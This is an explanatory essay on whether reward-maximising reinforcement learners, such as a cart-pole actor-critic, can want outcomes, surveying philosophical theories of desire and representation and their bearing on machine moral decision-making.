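# Whether reward-maximising machines want outcomes, and what machine moral decision-making would require

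## What is a reward-maximising system, and why ask whether it wants anything?

Reinforcement learning is a method of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that its future actions earn more reward. Researchers have used it to produce backgammon programs stronger than the best human players, and developers now use it in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots. People who build such systems talk about what the system is after or trying to get, usually without meaning it literally. The reward theory of desire, a philosophical account, holds that to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward, so anyone who accepts the theory has some reason to take this talk literally.

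Whether a machine wants anything matters because people use wants to explain each other's choices and, in part, to decide whom to praise or blame. A machine that wanted things might be a candidate for making moral decisions or for being blamed, unlike a pocket calculator. To judge this, we need some idea of what is inside the machine, and the simplest reward-maximising machines contain very little.

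### The parts of the machine

A standard teaching example is a cart that balances a pole. The cart runs along a track, a free hinge joins the pole to the cart, and the learner has to keep the pole from falling by pushing the cart left or right. Barto, Sutton and Anderson described the problem in 1983, and the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* documents a widely used version.

At each step the learner receives a *state*, a description of the situation. Here the state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and how fast that angle is changing. The learner then picks an *action*, a push of fixed strength to the left or right, and receives a *reward* of 1. An attempt ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track, or 500 steps have passed.

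The rule that assigns rewards is the *reward function*. The designers normally write it, and the learner cannot change it. It is the designers' only way of specifying what they want done, and they can get it wrong. For example, a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. The cart's reward function is very simple. It gives a reward of 1 whether the pole stands straight or leans at eleven degrees, and the pole affects the reward only because the rewards stop when it falls.

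The learner's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in a given situation. For the cart, the policy takes in the four numbers and gives out a probability of pushing right. Training is the search for a policy that earns a lot of reward over the whole attempt, and not merely on the next step, so there has to be some way of adding up rewards that arrive at different times. The usual way is to discount the later ones. With a discount of 0.99, the total is

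r₁ + 0.99 r₂ + 0.99² r₃ + …

so that a reward a hundred steps further off counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one. A cart that balanced its pole for ever, at 1 per step, would collect a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99), which is 100.

That total is not available in advance, so a learner predicts it, and the prediction is its *value estimate*. A state may give no reward now and still have a high value because reward tends to follow it. The simple cart learner stores such estimates and tendencies but does not predict where the pole will swing next, which makes it *model-free*. A *model-based* learner predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses by comparing them.

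### One push, in numbers

An *actor-critic learner* splits the work between two parts. The actor holds the policy and picks the pushes. The critic holds the value estimates and picks nothing. After each push the learner compares the critic's old estimate with something better informed, namely the reward that has just arrived plus the discounted estimate for the new state. The gap between them is the *reward prediction error*:

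error = r + 0.99 × V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, and V(s) and V(s′) are the value estimates for the states before and after the push.

Suppose the pole is leaning a little and V(s) is 20, which at 1 per step means about 22 more steps before the end. The actor pushes right, the pole swings back towards the vertical, and the reward is 1. V(s′) is now 22, or about 25 more steps, so the error is 1 + 21.78 − 20 = 2.78. If the old estimate had been exactly right, V(s′) would have been about 19.2, so the push has left the cart in a better position than the critic predicted.

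Now suppose that the same push sends the pole past 12 degrees and the attempt ends. The reward is still 1, because the Farama Foundation's version gives a reward for the final step too. But no further reward can follow, so V(s′) is 0 and the error is 1 + 0 − 20 = −19. In a version that gave no reward for the failing step, the error would be −20. Since the reward was 1 in both cases, the difference between the two errors came entirely from the value estimates, which are the learner's own predictions.

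Both parts of the learner then change. The critic's estimate for the old state moves by a fraction of the error. If the fraction is 0.1, V(s) goes from 20 to about 20.28 after the good push, and from 20 to 18.1 after the fall. The actor becomes more likely to repeat the push in that state if the error was positive, and less likely if it was negative. If the actor started with even odds between left and right, one common updating rule with the same fraction raises the probability of pushing right in that state from 50 per cent to about 57 after the error of 2.78. From the same starting point, the error of −19 lowers it to about 13.

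The last push before a fall often isn't the one that caused it, since the pole may already have been impossible to save several steps earlier. Over many attempts, the correction spreads back to the push that caused the fall. Once V(s) has dropped to 18.1, any state that leads into s will produce a lower error the next time, and its own estimate will drop too.

The errors shrink as the predictions improve. If a learner balanced the pole for ever and predicted exactly that, its value estimate would be 100 in every state it visited. The error at each step would be 1 + 99 − 100 = 0, so nothing in the learner would change even though rewards kept arriving.

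### Training and use

Everything so far happens during training. Once the cart balances the pole well enough, engineers normally freeze the *weights*, the adjustable numbers that store what the learner has learned, and use the actor to control the cart. They can delete the critic, because it never chose the pushes. The actor is now a fixed formula that turns four numbers into a push, and it keeps the pole up even though no reward arrives and nothing computes an error.

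Some systems keep learning while in use, as animals do all their lives, but developers usually freeze machines after training. Anyone who thinks the cart's controller wants something therefore has to say whether they mean the controller that rewards are still changing or the frozen one.

Language models go through the same two phases on a far larger scale. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment of text in a huge body of writing. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the state is the text so far, the action is the next fragment, and the policy is the model itself. The reward often comes indirectly from human judgement. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a second model to predict which answer people would prefer, and the second model's score serves as the reward. In mathematics and programming, the reward can instead come from an automatic check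 of whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests. Some of these methods keep a critic, while others instead compare each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same question.

*Learning Machine Morality* (2023) classes the training of language models on human preferences as "bottom-up", meaning that the model learns preferences from human behaviour without anyone having to state a moral principle. This is now slightly oversimplified, since some developers also write principles down and have a model grade answers against them. In both cases, the grading happens during training. When someone uses the finished model, its weights normally don't change. Its answers change as the conversation gives it more text to work from, but a user's thanks is not a reward in the technical sense unless the developers later collect the conversation and train on it.

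### Loose talk or literal truth

Anyone who watches the cart dart left to catch its pole will be tempted to say that it wants to keep the pole up. This may be shorthand. People also say that a thermostat wants the room at twenty degrees, and they could describe what it does without the word "wants" and lose nothing. For the cart, the longer description would be that training has made certain pushes likely in certain states because those pushes prolonged earlier attempts. By that standard the cart also "wants" to stay near the middle of the track, although people rarely say so, because straying too far ends the attempt too.

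The remark could also be literally true, if something in the machine does the job that a desire does in a person. Whether anything does depends on what that job is. If desire requires pleasure, a controller made of a few hundred numbers seems very unlikely to have desires. If it requires only a steady tendency to bring something about, the cart may qualify very easily, perhaps too easily. The reward theory of desire is interesting here because it explains desire in terms of learning from reward, which a reinforcement learner is designed to do.

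Neuroscience gives the literal reading some support. In the 1990s researchers recorded from dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys; dopamine is a chemical involved in how brains process reward. Early in training, the neurons fired when an unexpected drop of juice arrived. Later they fired at the signal that came before the juice, and hardly at all at the juice itself. When the expected juice failed to come, their activity fell below its resting level. A reward prediction error behaves in the same way, and computer scientists had worked out the equation before anyone made those recordings. The match is imperfect, because when juice comes early, the simplest version of the equation gives a negative error at the time the juice was originally due, and the neurons show no such dip. Still, it is close enough that the cart's learner and a mammal's brain plausibly share some machinery. Philosophers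 disagree about whether that machinery is what makes a mammal want things.

The vocabulary engineers use cannot settle whether such a system wants anything. They define the "goal" of an "agent" as collecting as much reward as possible, and "reward" as a number. Tan says in *Can Machines Have Desires?* (2019) that engineers perhaps apply the word "reward" rather loosely to the feedback, and that it takes an argument to show that their notion is the everyday one and that pursuing such rewards amounts to desiring them.

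### Three questions that people run together

If a delivery robot trained with a reward for fast deliveries knocks over a pedestrian, we can ask three questions. Did the robot want to arrive sooner? Could it have made a moral decision, weighing her safety as a reason to slow down? And is it morally responsible for her injury, meaning that it is a fitting target for blame, or did it only cause the injury?

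Whether a machine wants anything, whether it makes moral decisions, and who is responsible for the harm it causes are separate questions. A dog may take a sausage because it wants it, but few people would call that a moral decision. A robot that checked every route against a written list of prohibitions might keep pedestrians safe without wanting anything, though one can dispute whether checking a list is deciding morally. If the robot harmed a pedestrian, the company that built it might owe that person an apology and damages, whether or not the robot wanted anything or could make moral decisions.

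There are still reasons to consider the two questions together. AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgments as odd because they resemble both beliefs and desires. They resemble beliefs because people who make them are trying to get something right, and desires because people tend to act on them. If that is correct, a machine with no desires could have at most the belief-like part of a moral judgment, so we would need to know whether it wants anything before asking whether it can decide morally. A philosopher who holds that moral judgments are ordinary beliefs could skip that step.

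Moral decision-making in machines also has its own technical literature. In *Building machines that learn and think about morality*, Burr and Keeling relate the difference between model-free and model-based learning to "dual-process" accounts of human moral reasoning, in which people judge partly by quick reaction and partly by deliberation. *Learning Machine Morality* includes three case studies in which researchers built morality explicitly into reinforcement learners. Dargasz's (2025) master's thesis at Saarland University, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, takes up the same task, starting from moral reasons.

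Juanda Tan connected the question about desire to the one about moral decisions in that 2019 thesis, an undergraduate thesis in computer science and philosophy at Brown University. The catalogue record lists Christopher Hill as the advisor and also names Nomy Arpaly, who with the philosopher Timothy Schroeder developed the reward theory of desire on which Tan relies. In the abstract, Tan claims that the arguments matter for moral psychology, particularly for problems that arise when machines make moral decisions. Tan does not develop this claim in the thesis, which is more than fifty pages long and mentions morality once, in passing. Tan concludes that an actor-critic learner balancing a pole can plausibly have desires, but leaves open how one would get from there to a moral decision, or from a decision to blame.

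## What is it to want something?

Tan's conclusion that a pole-balancing learner can have desires rests on a theory of desire that many philosophers reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup, finds the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, keeps thinking about it, and feels that tea is a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these is the desire and which are its effects. The answer seldom matters for people, who usually have all of them together, but it matters for a machine, which could have one without any of the others.

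Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, lists three main answers from philosophers who take their lead from science: that desires essentially lead to action, that their essence is pleasure, or that they open us to learning from reward. An older answer is that wanting something means seeing it as good. Schroeder, who also wrote the encyclopedia's entry, defends the reward view, so he is surveying a dispute he takes part in, though he is frank about his theory's weak points. Some philosophers don't pick out a single feature. Among them are the interpretationists, who hold that a creature has desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well.

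### Wanting as a readiness to act

On the action theory, to want something is to be disposed to bring it about. Most philosophers who need a theory of desire for some other purpose assume this one. It appeals because we mostly find out what people want by watching what they do. Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get." But a person can want something without trying to get it, as when someone craves a mango but can't face the walk to the shop.

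This simple version of the theory counts some dispositions as desires when they aren't. A woman who stutters is disposed to stutter, but she doesn't want to. Defenders such as Michael Smith therefore say that wanting something is being disposed to do whatever one *believes* will bring it about. This version excludes the stutter but not Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player. The player, who doesn't want to double-fault, believes that serving in a certain way will make him do so, and the belief makes him so nervous that he serves in just that way.

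Warren Quinn's Radioman (1993) is the best-known counterexample to the action theory. Radioman is disposed to turn on any radio he sees to be off. He doesn't do it to hear anything, gets no pleasure from it, and can give no reason for it. Quinn argued that this disposition might explain why a particular radio is now playing, but that it gives Radioman no reason, even a weak one, to turn it on. Most readers conclude that he doesn't want the radios on, though he has the disposition that the action theory requires.

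It is harder to say what Radioman lacks. Quinn thought that he needed to see some good in what he was doing. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker disagree, in an essay that Lauria and Deonna (2017) summarise in *The Nature of Desire*. They argue that if Radioman did think it a fine thing for radios to be on, but could say nothing more about why, he would be just as baffling. They suggest that he lacks the wider dispositions that normally accompany a want, such as making long-term plans or adopting policies. If they are right, the case calls for a richer theory of action. Lauria and Deonna doubt that a policy of switching on radios would make him any less odd. The example seems to show that wanting takes more than a bare disposition to act, and to leave open what else it requires.

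Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers (1994) challenge the theory from the other direction, because they appear to want things without any disposition to act. They are intelligent, feeling creatures, rooted to the surface of their planet and passionately interested in the local weather. They can hope for sun and dread a storm, but they cannot behave in any way. One could reply that they have the disposition but lack the bodies to exercise it. Tan answers that, on so loose a notion, human beings would have a disposition to photosynthesise. A better reply for the action theorist may be that the Weather Watchers only *wish* for sun, as a person might wish never to have been born. That reply isn't absurd, but it looks like relabelling, because if a Weather Watcher grew legs and started walking towards the sunshine, it would be strange to say that it had only then begun to want it.

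On the simple action theory, the cart has a desire, because its controller is steadily disposed to push so as to keep the pole up, even after engineers freeze its weights. But Quinn's Radioman also has only a disposition, so anyone persuaded by that example should doubt this conclusion. On the refined version, the cart probably has no desire, because it is model-free and so has nothing resembling a belief about what a push will do to the pole. A model-based learner is more likely to qualify.

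### Wanting as pleasure

The case of the Weather Watchers suggests that feeling matters more to desire than movement does. On the simplest pleasure theory, to want something to be so is to be disposed to feel pleased when it seems to be so and displeased when it seems not to be. This explains the difference between someone who goes to a party because she wants to and someone who goes only because she thinks she ought to. It also implies that the Weather Watchers have desires and that Radioman does not want to turn on radios.

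Two lines of experiment count against it. *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts* (Lamb, Preston and colleagues, 1991) describes an experiment in which five volunteers with histories of injecting heroin pressed a lever to earn morphine. A light flashed at every hundredth press, and after 30 flashes (3,000 presses) the volunteer received an injection. Volunteers could earn one injection each weekday. It contained either a placebo or 3.75, 7.5, 15 or 30 milligrams of morphine, and the dose stayed the same for a week. The researchers also asked the volunteers whether they could detect the drug, what they thought it was and how much they liked it.

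The volunteers did not keep pressing for a placebo. Four of the five kept pressing for 3.75 milligrams of the drug, and all five did for every higher dose. Yet they reported feeling no different on 3.75 milligrams than on the placebo. Their reports at the middle doses were inconsistent, and only at the highest dose did they say they liked the drug and identify it as "dope". Lamb and colleagues concluded that how a drug makes people feel can be a poor guide to whether they will keep working for it.

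Tan takes the result to show that people can treat something as a reward without enjoying it, and adds that the volunteers can't have been pleased merely by the idea of getting morphine, or they would have worked for the placebo too. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because there were only five volunteers, and a pleasure too faint to show up on a questionnaire might still have been enough to keep them pressing. Some later evidence is consistent with the idea that small doses motivate people only weakly. In *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, Heishman, Schuh and Schuster let people work for either morphine or money. When the researchers raised the payment to $2 for each completed round of work, the subjects worked less for the lowest dose they had previously been willing to work for, but no less for the highest.

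The other line of experiment comes from the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who separates "wanting", the pull that a thing exerts, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. Rats show liking by licking their lips and paws at sweet food, and disgust by shaking their heads and wiping their mouths. Amphetamine, which raises dopamine, makes rats run faster towards sugary food but doesn't make them lick their lips more when they eat it. Rats with very little dopamine take hardly any interest in food and may starve unless someone feeds them, but they still show the usual signs of pleasure when sugar reaches their mouths. In a 1991 experiment by Berridge and Elliot Valenstein, electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a region involved in appetite, drove rats to eat without the expressions that go with enjoyment. These results are harder to explain away than the morphine study, because they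 show that wanting can rise or fall without a matching change in liking.

In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Declan Smithies has recently defended a pleasure theory meant to withstand such findings, which ties desire to the pleasure of imagining a thing rather than the pleasure of having it. On this theory, to want something is to feel, or be prone to feel, pleasure in what you imagine when you imagine having it, or displeasure when you imagine not having it. One of the examples that led to this change is Charlotte, who wants to watch a game of bossaball, a sport, but would lose interest as soon as she felt certain that she would or wouldn't see one. She therefore has no tendency to be pleased on believing that she will see a game. She still wants to see one, and the theory can explain this because she enjoys what she imagines when she imagines watching.

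The main argument for this theory is about self-knowledge. People have to ask or watch to find out whether somebody else wants another glass of wine, but they seem to know their own wants more directly. Smithies thinks they do this by noticing how the thought of another glass feels. If a want were a hidden disposition to act, they would have to infer it. A further argument starts from the premise that wanting something for its own sake always gives a person some reason to pursue it. Enjoying the thought of a thing is a way of finding it good, which explains why wanting it gives a reason to pursue it. Radioman takes no pleasure in the thought of radios playing, so he has no reason to go near them.

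Smithies says that rats that chase food they find disgusting are like Radioman, driven to pursue something they don't want, unless they enjoy the prospect of eating it. The same reply applies to the morphine study, since the published measures concern how the injection felt, not how it felt to look forward to the next one. The experiments therefore don't refute the theory, but only because it counts no amount of pursuit as evidence of wanting unless pleasure in imagination goes with it. Smithies accepts other counterintuitive consequences of the theory. It implies that a dutiful man who takes no pleasure in the thought of doing his duty doesn't want to do it, even if he does it every day, and that a contented father who enjoys daydreaming about a solitary life in the woods wants that life a little.

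On either pleasure theory, the cart wants nothing unless it feels something, and nobody has given a good reason to think it feels anything. Smithies's version also requires the ability to imagine things being otherwise, so an animal that felt pleasure but lacked this ability would have likes and dislikes but no desires. A model-based learner that predicted a long run of reward would still want nothing if the prediction didn't feel pleasant.

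### Wanting as seeing something as good

There are two objections to the idea that wanting something is simply believing it to be good. The idea is appealing because a person who judges that it would be good to go to a school meeting will often go for that reason alone, and it is natural to say that she wants to go. But people can believe something is good without wanting it. Lauria and Deonna imagine an Othello so depressed that he still thinks it good for Desdemona to do well but no longer wants it. The philosopher David Lewis also made the more technical objection that equating desires with such beliefs leads to inconsistency, because in standard decision theory a rational person revises beliefs and desires in different ways as evidence comes in.

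Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid both problems by saying that to want something is for it to *appear* good to you. Appearances can differ from beliefs, as when a stranger looks like someone famous to a person who knows better. Depressed Othello believes that Desdemona's happiness is good, but it doesn't appear good to him. Döring and Eker object that people can want to tell a joke while being well aware that they shouldn't. Animals are also a difficulty, because rats want to get away from cats, and it would be surprising if a rat represented anything as good.

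A reward learner is an interesting case for this theory because its value estimates rank situations from better to worse. But the critic's high estimate for an upright pole is just a prediction of how much reward will follow. Making that prediction amounts to seeing the upright pole as good only if the system already sees reward as good, and nothing in the arithmetic shows that it does.

### The reward theory

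The remaining theory starts from learning, which the cart undoubtedly does. *Three Faces of Desire* (Schroeder, 2004) set out the theory, and *In Praise of Desire*, which Schroeder wrote with Nomy Arpaly ten years later, developed it. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that to want P for its own sake is "to constitute P as a reward" (quoted in Pober, 2024, *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*), which is much more than having an impulse to act.

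In the technical sense used here, a reward for a creature is anything that triggers reinforcement learning in it, so a reward needn't be pleasant or earned. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the theory, to want something is to use representations of it to drive this kind of learning. The creature must therefore be able to represent the thing as well as learn from it.

The theory covers only *intrinsic* desires, which are desires for things one wants at least partly for their own sake. If Bob wants to walk to the shop only because he wants beer, his desire to walk is *instrumental*. Arpaly and Schroeder add *realizer* desires, which are desires for things that would be instances of what one wants. Someone who wants to be tolerant may want not to shout at a noisy reveller, because keeping quiet would be an instance of tolerance rather than a means to it. In their view, instrumental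 and realizer desires merely follow from intrinsic desires together with beliefs.

The theory is also about *standing* desires, which a person has even under anaesthetic, rather than *occurrent* ones, which are at work at a given moment. A parent's wish for a child to do well is mostly standing, and becomes occurrent when the school telephones. A burst of activity in the reward system is too brief to be a standing desire, so Schroeder identifies the desire with the way the system is organised, which is such that representing the desired thing would contribute to a learning signal. Pober compares the desire to a light bulb wired to a switch, where the connection exists whether or not the light is on.

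The word "contribute" matters in that account because a fully expected reward produces no learning signal, as with the perfect cart, whose errors are always zero. People don't stop wanting something just because they reliably get it. The expected reward still enters the calculation as the term r in the cart's equation, and leaving it out would have produced an error of −1.

The argument for this account of wanting starts from the premise that desire is a *natural kind*, a grouping that exists in nature and that science can investigate. People knew water as the stuff in rivers long before chemists discovered what it was. Similarly, people pick out desires by their familiar effects on action, feeling and thought, and science can investigate what in the brain produces those effects. Schroeder's answer is the system of dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrain, which helps to select actions,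 is one normal cause of pleasure, and influences attention. Its distinctive output, he argues, is a learning signal. If the word "desire" has referred to that system all along, then learning from reward is the essence of desire, and the effects on action and pleasure are only its usual consequences.

Carolyn Morillo had used the same method but concluded that activity in the dopamine system *is* pleasure. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that rats deprived of the system still enjoy tastes, and that some drugs cause pleasure without going through it. The system's activity therefore seems to cause pleasure rather than be identical to it.

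The theory implies that a creature could want sunny days without being able to move or feel anything, so long as it could represent sunshine and learn from it in the right way. The encyclopedia acknowledges that many people will find this outlandish. Nobody learns what a desire is by hearing about reinforcement. In its favour, the theory explains how a desire can stay equally strong while its effects vary, as when a tired parent does less for a child than a rested one but doesn't love the child any less.

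The theory also gives the expected answer about Radioman, since a bare disposition to turn on radios involves no learning signal. But a second Radioman could be identical except that turning on a radio did set off the signal in him. Pober calls this a fair worry and leaves it for another occasion. The case is awkward for anyone who hopes to extend the theory to machines, because this second Radioman, who learns from his radios but takes no pleasure in them and sees no point in them, is much like the cart during training.

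### What dopamine neurons signal

The argument from natural kinds works only if the dopamine system does what Schroeder says it does. Leonard Katz, who reviewed Schroeder's 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, praised its grasp of the science but thought its larger claims premature. He wrote that the dopamine signal responds to unpredicted reward and new predictions of reward, but also to novelty and uncertainty. About 14 per cent of midbrain dopamine neurons fire in response to unpleasant events such as pain, at least while there seems to be some prospect of controlling them. Katz suggested that the signal marks an opportunity or a challenge.

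Katz also found that the argument shifts between two senses of "reward". In everyday speech a reward is something deserved, or at least something a person knowingly works for, while in psychology it is whatever strengthens behaviour. Schroeder reasons that learning theory tells us what rewards are, that to be rewarded is to be given something one desires, and that learning theory therefore tells us what desires are. This argument works only if "reward" means the same thing in both premises. Katz's third complaint was about Schroeder's treatment of hunger. Because the desire for food comes and goes with appetite, Schroeder classes it as instrumental and says that the intrinsic desire is for a stable internal state, such as a certain level of blood sugar. Katz objected that a hungry child reaching for a roll surely wants to eat the roll.

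Scientists still disagree about what dopamine does. Berridge thinks it makes things attractive and is not chiefly a teaching signal, and in 2022 Jeong and colleagues argued that it conveys which events cause which. Pober cites both and grants that the midbrain circuit may not compute reward as Schroeder supposed, but he considers the idea that brains predict reward and learn from their errors "still safe". That may be too confident about dopamine, since Jeong's group offered its account as a rival to the prediction-error reading, though brains could compute such errors elsewhere.

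### Received and predicted reward

Jeremy Pober agrees with Schroeder and Arpaly that wanting is a state of the reward system, but argues that they chose the wrong state. The system tracks both the reward it is receiving now and the reward it predicts next. Schroeder and Arpaly tie desire to the reward received. Pober instead holds that to want something is to have a reward system that predicts it will be rewarding.

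Two examples show the difference between predicted and received reward. Marge has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea revolting, but she tries them at a dinner party to be polite and loves them. Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a boy. He buys one, and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it sickly. In made-up numbers, Marge's reward system predicted 0 and received 5, while Homer's predicted 5 and received 0. If desire depends on the reward received, Marge wanted frog legs before she tasted them, and Homer did not want the Milky Way even as he unwrapped it. It is much more natural to say that Homer wanted it and was disappointed, and that Marge began to want frog legs after tasting them.

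A defender of the original theory can say that Marge had always wanted things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs were among them, while Homer wanted a certain taste and was wrong about where to find it. Pober concedes that this is coherent and bases his argument on timing. Desires cause people to go and get things, so they have to be active before the thing arrives. The system can register received reward only once the thing is there, but it predicts reward earlier, as it did in the trained monkeys when a light signalled that juice was coming. So the momentary desire that moves an animal must be the system's predictive activity, and the standing desire must be whatever is ready to produce that activity, which Pober identifies as the system's readiness to respond to cues for the thing. The reward system itself has to make the prediction, so merely believing that one will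 enjoy frog legs isn't enough.

The timing argument is a good one about occurrent desires but is less decisive about standing ones, because a monkey's reward system responds to the light only because of how it responded to juice in the past. Schroeder could say that the want is this underlying response to juice, and that the prediction is how the want affects behaviour.

Arpaly and Schroeder had considered identifying desires with predictions but thought it impossible, because predictions can be true or false and desires can't. Someone who wants a sunny day and gets rain has not made a mistake. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*, meaning that beliefs are supposed to match the world, whereas the world is supposed to match our desires.

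Pober replies with Bence Nanay's distinction between what a mental state represents and what its owner should do with it. "It will be sunny in Boston tomorrow" can be the content of a belief or a desire, and in both cases it will turn out true or false. If the morning is overcast, someone who believed it would be sunny should give up the belief, while someone who wanted sun should switch on a weather-controlling machine if they had one. Because beliefs and desires differ in how they should be used, a desire could have a prediction as its content. This answers the claim that the identification is impossible. But when the Milky Way disappoints Homer, his reward system revises its prediction downwards, which is how one ought to treat a belief. Pober still needs to show that the same state also leads Homer to change the world, as desires do.

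On Schroeder's theory, what the cart wants depends on what produces the 1 in the equation and whether the learner represents it, while on Pober's it depends on the value estimates. The timing argument doesn't carry over neatly to an actor-critic learner, however, because the critic makes the predictions but doesn't choose the pushes. A learner that chooses by comparing the predicted reward of each action is closer to what Pober describes. If engineers freeze the cart's controller and delete the critic, the controller has neither a learning signal nor a prediction of reward, so on both theories it seems to want nothing, though it balances the pole as well as before.

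### From brains to machines

On a looser reading of Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, dopamine is only the way animals happen to want things, so the theory doesn't rule out wanting in machines. Defining wanting as a matter of dopamine would rule it out, and the published summary of their book does call intrinsic desires "states of the brain". But the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *In Praise of Desire* says the dopamine system *implements* the reward system in humans and many other animals. Pober follows a standard machine learning textbook in defining the reward system by its inputs, its outputs and the calculation between them, and mentions neurons afterwards. Tan argues that we shouldn't deny that a creature has rewards merely because its nervous system is different, and that the learning signal is what counts, however a system produces it. Schroeder himself left the exact nature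 of reward to the mathematical theory of reinforcement learning, which applies to the cart by design.

The comparison with water supports the opposite view. In a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, a distant planet has lakes of a clear, drinkable liquid with a different chemical make-up from water, and Putnam concluded that it isn't water. A machine's learning signal could likewise resemble desire without being the same kind of thing. Whether it is the same kind depends on how finely we classify things. Arpaly and Schroeder require only that scientists find the kind useful, at the relevant level, for explaining and predicting psychological phenomena. The cart and the monkey belong together if we classify them by the equation for prediction error, provided that the monkey's brain really uses it, but not if we classify them by everything the monkey's reward system does.

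The reason for sorting by the equation is weaker for machines than for brains. Schroeder identified the dopamine system with desire because it underlies action, pleasure and attention together. The cart's learning signal changes how it pushes, but the cart has no pleasure or attention for the signal to explain. A reward theorist can consistently reply that pleasure and attention are only effects of desire, and that a desire might lack them. But someone who thinks that wanting requires feeling can accept all the neuroscience. They can agree that the dopamine system causes pleasure in animals, and say that its states are desires for that reason, so similar states in a cart would not be. The experiments show that pursuit and pleasure can separate, but they can't show whether pursuit, pleasure or learning counts as wanting.

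So the reward theory can be extended to machines, but only if we accept that wanting requires no feeling. Even then, a learning signal isn't enough, because the system must also represent what it wants. The cart receives a reward of 1 at every step whether its pole is straight or leaning, and it isn't obvious that anything inside the cart represents an upright pole.

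## Does a simple reward learner treat outcomes as rewards in the sense that wanting needs?

Tan thinks it does. Laid out premise by premise, the argument is this:

1. To want something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward.
2. To constitute something as a reward, a system must represent it, and the representation must tend to contribute to a positive learning signal.
3. An actor-critic learner has representations, and one of them, the reward number r, contributes to a positive learning signal.
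4. So an actor-critic learner can want things.

The first premise is Schroeder's theory. In the second, Tan calls a signal "positive" if it makes the system more disposed to seek whatever produced it. This doesn't require the signal to be above zero or the system to like anything. The third premise needs a theory of representation, because a number inside a computer doesn't stand for anything merely because a programmer labelled it "angle" or "reward".

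### What makes an internal state a representation

Cognitive scientists often explain how a person, animal or machine manages a task by supposing that something inside it stands for something outside (Martínez 2025, *Mental Representation*). Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, argues that what an inner state stands for depends on how it helps the system carry out a task. Tan adopts this view.

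A system has a task, in Shea's sense, only if it produces some outcome robustly, across a range of inputs and relevant conditions. A ball that shakes itself will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but it doesn't qualify because it shakes in the same way wherever it is. The system must also produce the outcome because natural selection favoured it, because it kept the organism alive, because the system learned it from feedback, or because someone designed the system to produce it. As an example of design, Shea imagines a robot built to find a power source and use the energy to blow itself up, which neither learning nor selection would have favoured.

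Given a task, an inner state can represent a condition in the world if it carries information about that condition and the system makes use of the information. In symbols, a state F carries information about a condition G if

P(G | F) ≠ P(G)

so that the state makes the condition more likely or less likely than it would otherwise be. The correlation must also hold for the same underlying reason across the cases the system meets, so that it isn't a fluke. Since any state correlates with a great many things, Shea picks the correlation that most directly explains how the system manages its task. When a fly passes, certain cells in a frog's eye fire, and their firing correlates both with little black things and with food. The correlation with little black things explains how frogs get fed only if we add that little black things near frogs are usually food. The correlation with food explains it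 without any addition, so on Shea's account the cells represent food.

### The cart represents its pole

The trained cart meets these conditions. It keeps the pole up whether the pole starts to fall left or right. Tan contrasts it with a controller that always pushes right, which would succeed only if the hinge stopped the pole from tipping left. The cart's behaviour also has the right sort of history, since the results of earlier pushes made certain pushes more likely during training. Engineers also designed it to balance poles, which is a second way to qualify, although Tan leaves the design condition out. The number for the pole's angle rises and falls with the real angle, and the actor uses it to choose a push. If a faulty sensor added five degrees to every reading and the pole fell, the natural explanation would be that the cart had the angle wrong.

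An engineer could trace every number from the sensor to the motor and explain each push without mentioning that any of the numbers is about a pole. Frances Egan raised a general objection of this kind in a review of Shea's book. Shea lists among her main objections that, on his account, the contents of representations don't explain anything. He defends representation by first observing that certain features tend to occur together. Processes such as learning favour robust outcomes, and Shea says in another reply to critics that relying on useful correlations and internal computation is a good way to achieve robustness. Two carts with different sensors and motors might have no wiring in common, yet both would balance the pole by keeping track of its angle. This seems a good enough reason to say that the cart represents the angle.

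Tan uses Shea's theory to explain desires, but Shea sets beliefs and desires aside. He offers the theory for simpler states, such as those that adjust your gait as you walk down a crowded street, and he opens his book with a remark by Martin Davies that correlation and function are unlikely to account for what beliefs are about. This may not matter much, because Schroeder holds, as Pober reports, that a desire gets its content from the creature's ordinary capacities to perceive and think. A cart that can represent an upright pole would then already have the capacity that gives a desire about one its content.

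### What the reward number is about

A learner can have representations without having one that plays the right part in learning. Tan argues that r plays this part because the learner subtracts its estimate from the reward, r. If it subtracted the reward from the estimate and nothing else changed, it would come to favour pushes that gave less reward than it had predicted. The order of subtraction therefore makes the learner pursue r.

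This shows that r works as a reward, but not that it represents anything. Shea points out that an outcome can reinforce the behaviour of an organism that cannot represent it. On the standard cart, r fails his test for carrying information. The reward is 1 at every step, including the last, so P(the pole is nearly upright | r = 1) equals P(the pole is nearly upright). r would carry information only by comparison with moments when no attempt is under way, and the learner does nothing at those moments. It learns of a fall from a separate signal that the attempt is over.

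In the version that gives no reward for the failing step, r varies, and a 1 indicates that the pole and the cart are still within their limits, so r might count as a representation. But the two versions should train much the same controller, and it would be strange if a single number at the end of each attempt determined whether the cart wanted something.

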